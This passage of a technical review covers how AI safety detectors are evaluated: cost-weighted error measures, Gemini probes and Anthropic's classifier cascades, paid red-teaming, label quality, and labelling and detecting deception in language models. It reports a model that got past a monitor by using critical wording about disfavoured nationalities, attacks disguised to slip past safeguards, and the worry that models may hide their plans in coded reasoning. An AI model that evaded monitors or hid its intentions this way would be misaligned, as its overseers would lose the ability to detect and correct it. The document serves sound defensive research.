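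| Component and decision | Classifier A | Classifier B | Gain per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable, classified as durable | 27% | 43% | $15 |
| Durable, classified as short-lived | 23% | 7% | −$35 |
| Short-lived, classified as durable | 15% | 18% | −$335 |
| Short-lived, classified as short-lived | 35% | 32% | $165 |
| Average gain | $3.50 | −$3.50 | |

Classifier B gets 75% of the components right, compared with 62% for A, and has better precision and recall for durable components. But B makes the factory lose money, because it makes the expensive mistake slightly more often than A.

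One might conclude that the factory should simply have counted how many short-lived components each classifier recognised, since A wins on that measure. Dyrland and colleagues show that this does not work either. If the gain from a correctly classified durable component rises to $45 and the loss from a misclassified one to $65, B earns $7.30 per component and A $4.70, although the expensive mistake is as expensive as before. The only reliable method is to multiply and add:

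$$\text{average gain} = \sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here *C* is the share of cases with decision *i* and true class *j*, and *U* is the gain or loss from each such case. Dyrland and colleagues argue from decision theory that every sound measure for comparing classifiers has this form. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, qualifies when both kinds of error are equally bad, and recall qualifies when only catching the bad cases matters. Precision and the AUROC never qualify, because whatever the gains and losses are, each ranks some pair of classifiers in the wrong order.

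One objection is that nobody knows how bad it is to miss a request for help with a biological weapon, or how many harmless chemistry questions would have to be wrongly flagged to be equally bad. Dyrland and colleagues reply with a simulation in which they compared random pairs of classifiers using moderately wrong estimates of each error's severity. These estimates put 4% of the pairs in the wrong order, while accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly), the best of the popular measures they tested, got 8.7% wrong. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter for detectors. The simulation treated every mix of the two classes as equally likely, so a base rate of one in 10,000 almost never came up, and estimates of a catastrophe's severity may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

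Still, a very rough estimate of how bad each kind of error is can be enough to choose a threshold. Suppose that missing a bad case is as bad as *c* false alarms. In the example with a million conversations, going from never flagging to a false positive rate of 0.1% catches about 26 more bad cases and raises 1,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile if *c* is above 39. Going from 0.1% to 1% catches 64 more bad cases and raises another 9,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile if *c* is above 141. Going from 1% to 5% catches only seven more and raises another 40,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile if *c* is above about 5,400. A developer who can only say that a miss is somewhere between 200 and 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore choose the 1% rate.

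Kramár and colleagues built their costs into the weighted average that they used to choose thresholds for Gemini's probes. With an error rate *e* and a weight *w* for each data set, it is:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

False alarms on everyday traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights do not necessarily mean that a false alarm on everyday traffic is ten times as bad as a missed attack.

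But the weights apply to error rates. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, each percentage point of false alarms would affect about 10,000 times as many requests as each percentage point of missed attacks. With weights of 50 and 5, one missed attack would then count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues do not publish the base rate of attacks, so the actual ratio is unknown, and it would change if attacks became more common.

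If a detector's scores are calibrated, the badness of a miss relative to a false alarm can also guide the decision on a single case. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 75% of cases with a score of 0.75 are actually bad. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, it is worth flagging any case with a probability of being bad above 1/101, or about 1%. The AUROC does not measure calibration, as Baker and colleagues note, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

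A change in the base rate also makes a detector's scores miscalibrated. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are bad, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a case is bad are 9 to 1. In traffic where one case in 10,000 is bad, and nothing else has changed, the odds for the same score are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The developer can correct for this if the base rate is known. Otherwise it is safer to use the scores only to rank cases and to set the threshold on real traffic.

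### Gemini's probes under changed conditions

All these measures describe errors on a particular set of cases. Kramár and colleagues studied what happens when the cases change. Their probes read activations from the middle layer of the monitored model. They trained most of the probes on only 3,175 examples, nearly all short and none very long, then tested them on nine sets that all differed in some way from the training data. Even the everyday requests differed, since those used in training came from one Google product and those used in testing were coding requests from another.

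Four of the sets were harmless: everyday coding requests, the same kind of request inside very long prompts, short questions about security, and longer conversations about security. The other five contained attacks: short requests, requests inside very long prompts, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and two sets of requests disguised to get past safeguards. The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they were based on requests that also appeared in the training data.

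The table gives some of the results. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The selected probe is of this type, and it averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

| Detector | False alarms, everyday short | False alarms, everyday very long | Missed, short attacks | Missed, very long prompts | Missed, several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
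| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
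| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

With the same weights and threshold, the averaging linear probe missed only 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but nearly every attack in very long ones. This distribution shift turned a mediocre detector into a useless one. The failure did not show up in the false-alarm rate, which was only 0.5% on harmless long prompts.

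With the highest running average in place of the average, the linear probe missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The harmless long prompts were probably flagged because a very long prompt has too many chances to produce a stray high score.

Kramár and colleagues found two better remedies. The first was to collect data from the new setting, as Breiman had recommended. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share of attacks it missed in long prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The second was to change the probe's formula. The probe they selected was trained without long prompts and missed 3.0% of the attacks in them.

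Neither remedy helped much with other kinds of shift. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, and the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised. Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the disguised ones. Large language models may have done better because they are trained on far more kinds of text than a small probe, but shift can affect them too, as Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts.

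Overall, the best probes came close to the two larger prompted models and did better than the smallest. In the results table, one variant of the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which puts it behind both Flash and Pro, although the paper's text ranks it above all the language models.

The order among the best probes is even less informative. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they resampled these training runs, the selected probe beat its closest rival 51% of the time and beat the linear probes every time. Some of the test sets are also small. All the false alarm rates for harmless security conversations are multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations.

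The ranking of detectors depends on how the errors are weighted. In an earlier version of their study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but they raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. They also published the results under the old weights, which move Flash from first place to eighth. Under those weights, an attention probe that misses 92% of the attacks in very long prompts ties with Pro for third. Any weighted average can hide a complete failure on one kind of input if the weight for that input is small enough, so studies need to publish the separate error rates as well.

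### Combining a probe with a language model

A developer can combine a probe and a prompted language model in a cascade. To set the cascade's two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by assuming that the language model handles every case. They then move cases to the probe from either end of its ranking, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per language-model call saved. Moving cases to the probe sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right about some cases that the language model gets wrong.

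At one setting, a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results, but the cost saving is much larger than this uncertainty.

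Anthropic has used the same design to guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model writes to fit a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. The first version, from 2025, added 23% to the compute needed to run the protected model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of successors. For a fair comparison, it generally sets thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the refusal rate fixed, the remaining differences are in how much harm gets through and how much compute the system uses.

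| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard model that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a guard model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 1/40 of the compute of the single guard model, and about 1/29 of the compute of the previous generation. Most of the final reduction comes from replacing the small guard model in the first stage with a probe. The small model used about a third as much compute per case as the large one, processed every case, and passed about 10% of them to the large one. If the large model uses 1 unit of compute per case, that cascade used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost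 no compute and passes on 5.5% of cases, so the new cascade uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

For the cases the probe passes on, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score and the guard model's. On about 7,000 attempts collected from earlier tests, this combination let less through than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the guard model's than two guard models' scores did with each other, so the probe could correct some of the guard model's mistakes. They chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new attempts.

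Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous-generation system had a rate of only 0.073% in their own tests. The improvement over that system is modest, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Counting what attackers find

To measure serious failures, Anthropic used paid testers rather than a fixed test set. The testers looked for a single method that would get the protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The rate in the table's serious failures column is the number of such methods divided by the number of attempts.

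This kind of test, called red-teaming, has an advantage over a fixed collection of attacks when the harm comes from people who adapt. A fixed collection tests a detector on what people have already tried, whereas paid attackers look for whatever the current detector misses. In effect, they search for the distribution shift that most reduces its performance.

But these rates are based on very few failures. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, two in 226,000 on the single guard model, five in 569,000 on the first cascade and one in 198,000 on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four failures on average. If failures were independent, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison between the final system and the two intermediate ones is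 weaker still.

The result also depends on who attacks, how hard they try and what they are paid. The systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds. No paid participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two guard models, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools. A low yield is therefore evidence of how well a system resists certain people making a certain amount of effort, and it would mean little without a measure of that effort, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 1,736 hours for the final system.

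### What a performance figure covers

Developers can measure false alarms far better than misses. Anthropic ran its final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, and since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that. Establishing this required no labelled conversations. Precision is less certain, but if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

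There is no such shortcut for measuring recall. A harmful exchange that the detector misses looks like other unflagged traffic, and finding a few dozen of them at a base rate of one in 10,000 would mean reading hundreds of thousands of conversations. So developers measure recall on attacks that they have written, collected or paid for, and have to assume that real attacks are similar. This assumption is riskier for misalignment, because Anthropic itself built the backdoors that the 2024 probe detected, and a model that came to deceive its developers through ordinary training might work quite differently internally.

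A good performance result therefore applies to particular data. For example, the selected Gemini probe misses 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of those in very long prompts, at a threshold that flags 0.7% of everyday coding requests, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model. If the reference labels are sound, such a result is reliable and is enough to choose between detectors for traffic of the same kind, but it does not extend to kinds of input that nobody tested. If Kramár and colleagues had used only short prompts, they would have found that the averaging probe misses about one attack in seven. More testing on short prompts would not have revealed that it misses almost every attack in long ones, though someone who looked at its formula might have guessed this.

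## Whether the labels measure the harm

Every error rate in the previous section measures how often a detector disagrees with a set of reference labels. If the labels record something other than the harm a developer cares about, the error rate can overstate or understate how well the detector finds that harm. With harmful content, the main difficulty is agreeing on a definition and applying it consistently. With misalignment, researchers often can't tell which label is right, even when they have the whole transcript.

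### Labelling the request or the response

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers to help with the user's own network, and another lists the steps. Labelling only the request marks both exchanges as equally harmful, so the label must cover the whole exchange to distinguish the refusal from the instructions.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often labels on prompts differ from labels on responses. They gave seven open models 6,000 prompts from four public collections, which label 53% of the prompts malicious. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It labelled only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses harmful, and its labels matched the prompt labels about half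 the time. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were labelled safe, so a detector that reproduced the prompt labels would have a precision of at most 7% against the response labels.

Part of this gap comes from the definition of "malicious". In two of the collections, which supply about 84% of the malicious prompts, the word means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection can succeed without producing anything harmful. The study therefore supports the claim that labels made for one definition do not fit another more strongly than the claim that harmful requests usually get harmless answers.

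Existing detectors have the same trouble with a new definition. Mishra and colleagues tested five of them on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, 3.56% of them harmful, and then fine-tuned each on other pairs labelled the same way. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are guard models designed to read both prompts and responses. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are classifiers designed for prompts, and LAYA is a more general text classifier.

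| Detector, given prompt and response | Precision, off the shelf | Precision, fine-tuned | Recall, off the shelf | Recall, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 75% | 45% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 50% | 58% | 74% | 76% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 47% | 61% | 43% | 75% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 8% | 64% | 61% | 76% |
| LAYA | 6% | 60% | 54% | 72% |

The developers of these detectors had trained them to apply other definitions, so the low figures do not prove that the detectors were bad. Besides teaching the detectors a definition, fine-tuning familiarised them with prompts from the same four collections as the test. The researchers also chose new thresholds for the fine-tuned versions.

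The detectors may also have learned Gemini's way of labelling, because it labelled both the training and the test data. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs as a check. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, while Gemini marked 163. The published agreement rates imply that the second person marked as harmful only 94 of the 163 pairs that Gemini did. A detector that copied this person exactly would have a recall of 58% against Gemini's labels, compared with 88% for the fine-tuned Llama Guard. The comparison is rough, because harmful pairs are about four times as common in this sample as in the test set. Even so, a higher score might reflect closer agreement with Gemini about borderline cases rather than better recognition of harm.

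Whether to label the request or the exchange depends on the detector's purpose. A company looking for users who seek attack code needs labels on requests, like those for Gemini's probes, while one that wants to keep harmful text from reaching users needs labels on responses.

### Judges that disagree about harm

Two judges can apply the same instructions very differently, even when both see the whole exchange. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected over seven million responses from 21 open models and had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' estimates of how often models refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often models complied harmfully with toxic requests had a correlation of only 0.356.

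A refusal is easy to recognise because it usually begins with something like "I cannot". The judges differed most over responses that mixed help with disclaimers or gave help indirectly. In one example, a user asks for reasons pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and a model answers with a list that includes emotional support. The judges' instructions define unsafe compliance as generating, agreeing with or assisting in toxic, harmful or discriminatory content. The instructions don't make clear whether this list qualifies, or how much a warning at the top would affect the label.

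One of the two researchers reviewed 50 cases where the Llama and Qwen judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers add up to more than 50, so the researcher must have counted some differing labels as equivalent, perhaps by treating refusal and safe compliance as one category. The check therefore gives only weak support for preferring the Llama judge.

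On a hate speech benchmark, the Llama judge labelled 0.11% of one model's responses to toxic prompts as harmful compliance, and the Qwen judge labelled 1.12%. If the Llama judge's labels were correct, about nine in ten of the Qwen judge's harmful labels for that model were wrong.

### How small labelling errors swamp rare harm

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations are harmful. The labellers recognise all 100 of these, but they also label 2% of the harmless conversations as harmful.

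| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Actually harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 298 | 9,702 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the harmful labels (198 of 298) are wrong, although the labellers classified 98% of the conversations correctly. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 harmful conversations, but when scored against these labels it would appear to miss 198 cases and have a recall of 34%. If it ranked the harmless conversations at random, its measured AUROC would be 0.67. A detector that repeated all the labellers' mistakes would get a perfect score, even though two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

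A detector can't learn to repeat random labelling mistakes, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. If labellers mark every question about poisons as harmful, a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and a test labelled by the same people will count these mistakes as correct.

The calculation is the precision formula with the labeller in place of the detector. If π is the share of harmful cases, *s* the share of them that the labeller marks as harmful and *e* the share of harmless cases that the labeller marks as harmful, then

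$$\text{share of harmful labels that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)e}$$

In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, only about 2% of the conversations the same labellers marked as harmful would be harmless. Label quality measured on a balanced sample, like a detector's precision, can therefore be a poor guide to what it would be in real traffic.

Developers can correct much of this with little work by having someone reread only the 298 conversations labelled harmful. That would miss harmful conversations labelled harmless. If the labellers had overlooked ten of the 100 harmful conversations, a perfect detector would seem to raise ten false alarms. Rereading also helps only if a careful reader can tell which label is right, and for deception they often can't.

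### Plans and reflexes

Detectors of strategic deception need examples in which a model misleads someone on purpose. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from animal research to separate such cases from simpler ones. Passive deception involves no choice, as when a stick insect's body fools predators. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, either innate, like an opossum playing dead, or learned. A dog, for instance, may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet simply because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, an agent acts because of the effect it expects on someone else's beliefs. For example, a poker player who bluffs would play differently if they thought their opponent would see through it.

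The same behaviour can often be either conditioned or tactical. To find out which the dog's whining is, one could see what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a habit. Similarly, one could change a language model's prompt so that the lie would no longer work, and see whether the model still tells it.

Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model could have planned this concealment, or it could have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because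 the training task was so narrow, but the summaries alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The backdoored models in the previous section raise the same doubt, since misbehaving when a trigger appears could be a reflex.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional situation. In one prompt from MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The president asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has reasons to hide one. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which it snapped to attention and assured the president that everything was secure. MASK's procedure would label this a lie, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, and an actor who says false lines isn't trying to fool the audience.

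To test this reading, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. All except the smaller Gemma model rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real developers. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts. It very often named an AI safety or machine learning researcher for MASK, but seldom for the real prompts. These results are suggestive, although asking about realism may itself raise a suspicion that the model would not otherwise have had.

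An instruction can also produce something that looks like a lie. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that this was meant to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter may have been an attempt to refuse while still following the instruction, since an answer meant to deceive the user would hardly have included that explanation.

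Most tests also assume that a model keeps its beliefs from one conversation to the next, so that a contradiction reveals a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. If Gemini then claims to be Qwen, it contradicts what it would otherwise have said about itself. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up the new identity. Telling it to stop role-playing seldom worked, although the same request almost always ended the MASK personas. The request did work when the system prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

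These doubts affect a large part of the research, because benchmarks for deception probes commonly use system prompts to create the contrast between honest and deceptive cases. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) claims that all existing benchmarks do this, which is an overstatement, since some include models fine-tuned to lie.

### Ways around the problem

A detector could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues expect much the same labelling problems, because a trigger can produce a false statement by reflex, a role-play can contain one, and a prompt can change what the model believes. A model can also mislead someone without stating anything false.

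Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried this approach on about 200,000 examples. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, it changed about a quarter of the labels. Some answers that had seemed to flatter the user had only varied at random. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, with ten or fewer examples of each kind. Detectors trained on half the kinds of lie reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those kinds but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned superficial features of each setting, but also that some of the labelled lies may not have been lies. This makes it hard to tell how much of the failure is due to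 the detectors.

Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly reliable. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. Every example labelled deceptive also contains words about deceiving, so a detector could get a perfect score by learning to spot those words. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but worry that later models may not write down their plans or may write them in a code.

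A third approach is to train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it. Fine-tuning on false answers may only teach the model to give them by reflex. Researchers can instead fine-tune it on many documents that treat an invented fact as true, but this doesn't always make the model believe the fact, so they still have to check. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief well.

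Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did You Lie?*, 2026) examined seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave in secret. For most, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they claimed. They then trained 13 models of their own, some of which infer the user's gender, adapt their answers to it and deny knowing it. The researchers confirmed the belief in the chain of thought and in new tasks where the model had to use it without being asked about it. They measured detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Median scores for two probes and a method based on answers to unrelated questions ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only from 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

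A judge that read the chain of thought still reached 0.82, but the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the lies, which favours such a judge. They also note that proving a model holds the belief it denies is already a kind of lie detection, so a test built from proven lies leaves out lies that nobody can detect.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act in realistic settings, because a model's actions can contradict its claims. However, real incidents have more possible explanations than simple tests, and in 2025 the group thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in such settings at all. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. The group objects that nobody could show that this had worked, though they do not claim that it will fail. A developer would want evidence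 that the detector had generalised before pausing a release because of it.

They also propose a test that doesn't require a label for each statement. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps, and one of them gets the lie detector. If the detector works, the model that has it should win more than half the time. But in a game such as Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that requires lying, a detector could help by recognising the role rather than the lies. Current models may also struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning, and an opponent who can read that reasoning doesn't need a lie detector.

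### Whether looking inside solves the problem

A capable schemer could behave exactly like an honest model, but that doesn't show that a method for reading its internal state works. Smith and colleagues say that many of their labelling problems apply equally to methods that read a model's internals and to questioning the model about its lies. Both kinds of method need validation on known cases.

A direction with a plausible name may not detect what it is named for. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions. In one set of replies from Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of 139 lies were such denials, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. The researchers built "persona directions" by subtracting the model's average activations in honest roles from those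 in deceptive roles. They then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded identically: "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, no persona direction separated these lies from the honest replies better than random directions might.

Labelled cases with identical wording showed that the directions had mostly tracked the wording. A different direction, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on a fourth. A model's internals can therefore carry information that its text lacks, but the researchers could establish this only because they had independent evidence of what the models knew.

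Reading a model's internals may also fail to settle what it believes. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in plain conversation its only actions are its words. Several attributions may fit equally well, and even if it is useful to describe a model as having a belief, the model need not store that belief anywhere a probe could easily find.

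Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working detector. For a detector to generalise, deceptive cases must have something in common that it can detect. Interrogating people works, to the extent it does, because liars are more often stressed. Current models give a similar sign when they have to write out a complicated deceptive plan. Inside a model, detection would be easiest if some feature were active whenever the model deceives, whether it causes the deception or accompanies it. A feature that separates true from false statements would also help.

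A model may have no internal feature that sets its deceptive outputs apart. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored replies, some of them deceptive, in which the deceptive replies are stored no differently from the rest. A more realistic comparison is a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its search may often produce discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though the program has no internal representation of a discovered attack. If a model's deception arose in this way, people could recognise the pattern in its behaviour, but a probe trained on some instances might not detect the next.

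## What it means for a detector's parameters to be interpretable

Researchers can misname what a detector's weights respond to, as the persona directions that mostly tracked the wording of a denial show. To check such a name, we first need a definition of "interpretable". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people in terms they can follow, but find little agreement on how to measure it. Much of the research, they write, relies on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already reviewed the literature and concluded that the word covers several different ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

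### Four senses of the word

The most demanding sense of interpretability, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person who has the inputs and parameters can work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. The earlier point score for weapons and quantities easily meets this standard. Jiao and Anderson's linear probe only multiplies and adds, but it has 2,560 weights, so a single score would take about seven hours at ten seconds per multiplication. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable as such. A long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Researchers can also measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct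 answers.

A classifier with few parameters can also depend on inputs that take many more parameters to compute. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a "harm direction" at every layer of a language model. It condenses the scores into seven numbers, such as the final score, the average and the first layer at which the score passes a threshold. A small network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt. A logistic regression with only eight parameters does nearly as well, and anyone could work out its result on paper. But the seven numbers come from 32 directions with 4,096 weights each, or 131,072 weights in all, which is too many to check by hand.

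In another sense, a detector is interpretable if each parameter stands for something a person can name. Lipton calls this decomposability, and his example is a decision tree in which each branch has a plain description, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs need names too, so a linear probe on raw activations doesn't meet this standard. Such a probe often has algorithmic transparency, Lipton's term for understanding the training method well enough to prove, for instance, that it always arrives at the same solution. Such a proof is reassuring about the training but doesn't show what the weights mean. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to break activations into features that people can name.

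In a detector of AI behaviour, a parameter might also reflect a quantity that the monitored model uses to decide what to do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, stresses that a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model uses. For example, a feature that is active on text in the style of hacking forums could be correctly named "hacking-forum style" and predict attack requests well, even if the model ignored style when deciding whether to help.

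Finally, a detector can output a written explanation of its decision, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. Lipton classes this as post-hoc explanation, which can be informative without revealing how the model works. He points out that people are interpretable mainly in this sense, and that we may use different processes to make decisions than to explain them.

### Why linear weights can mislead

Even with named inputs, the weights of a linear detector are easy to misread. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made the point about brain recordings, and a version with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose that one input rises with harmful intent *s* and also with technical vocabulary *d*, while a second input rises only with technical vocabulary:

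$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives *s* exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Four invented requests show how this works.

| Request | *s* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, technical | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, technical | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

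A detector that used only *x*₁ would rank the harmless technical request above the harmful plain one. Subtracting *x*₂ corrects this, so *x*₂ gets a negative weight as large as the positive weight on *x*₁. *x*₂ averages 1.5 among both the harmful and the harmless requests, so on its own it does not help tell them apart. Someone who read the weights as facts about harm would wrongly conclude that technical vocabulary is a sign of innocence.

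Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to subtract an age-dependent baseline, and it gives age a weight only for that reason. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That is a little too strong, because the weights correctly describe the detector, even though they don't describe harm: if *x*₂ rises by 1 and *x*₁ stays the same, the score falls by 1.

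The size of the weight doesn't give a suppressor away either. If *x*₂ measures technical vocabulary with some independent error *e*, the best weight on *x*₂, relative to the weight on *x*₁, is

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

which can lie anywhere between 0 and −1.

Haufe and colleagues proposed looking at a different quantity. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, they replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the detector's output *f*(*x*):

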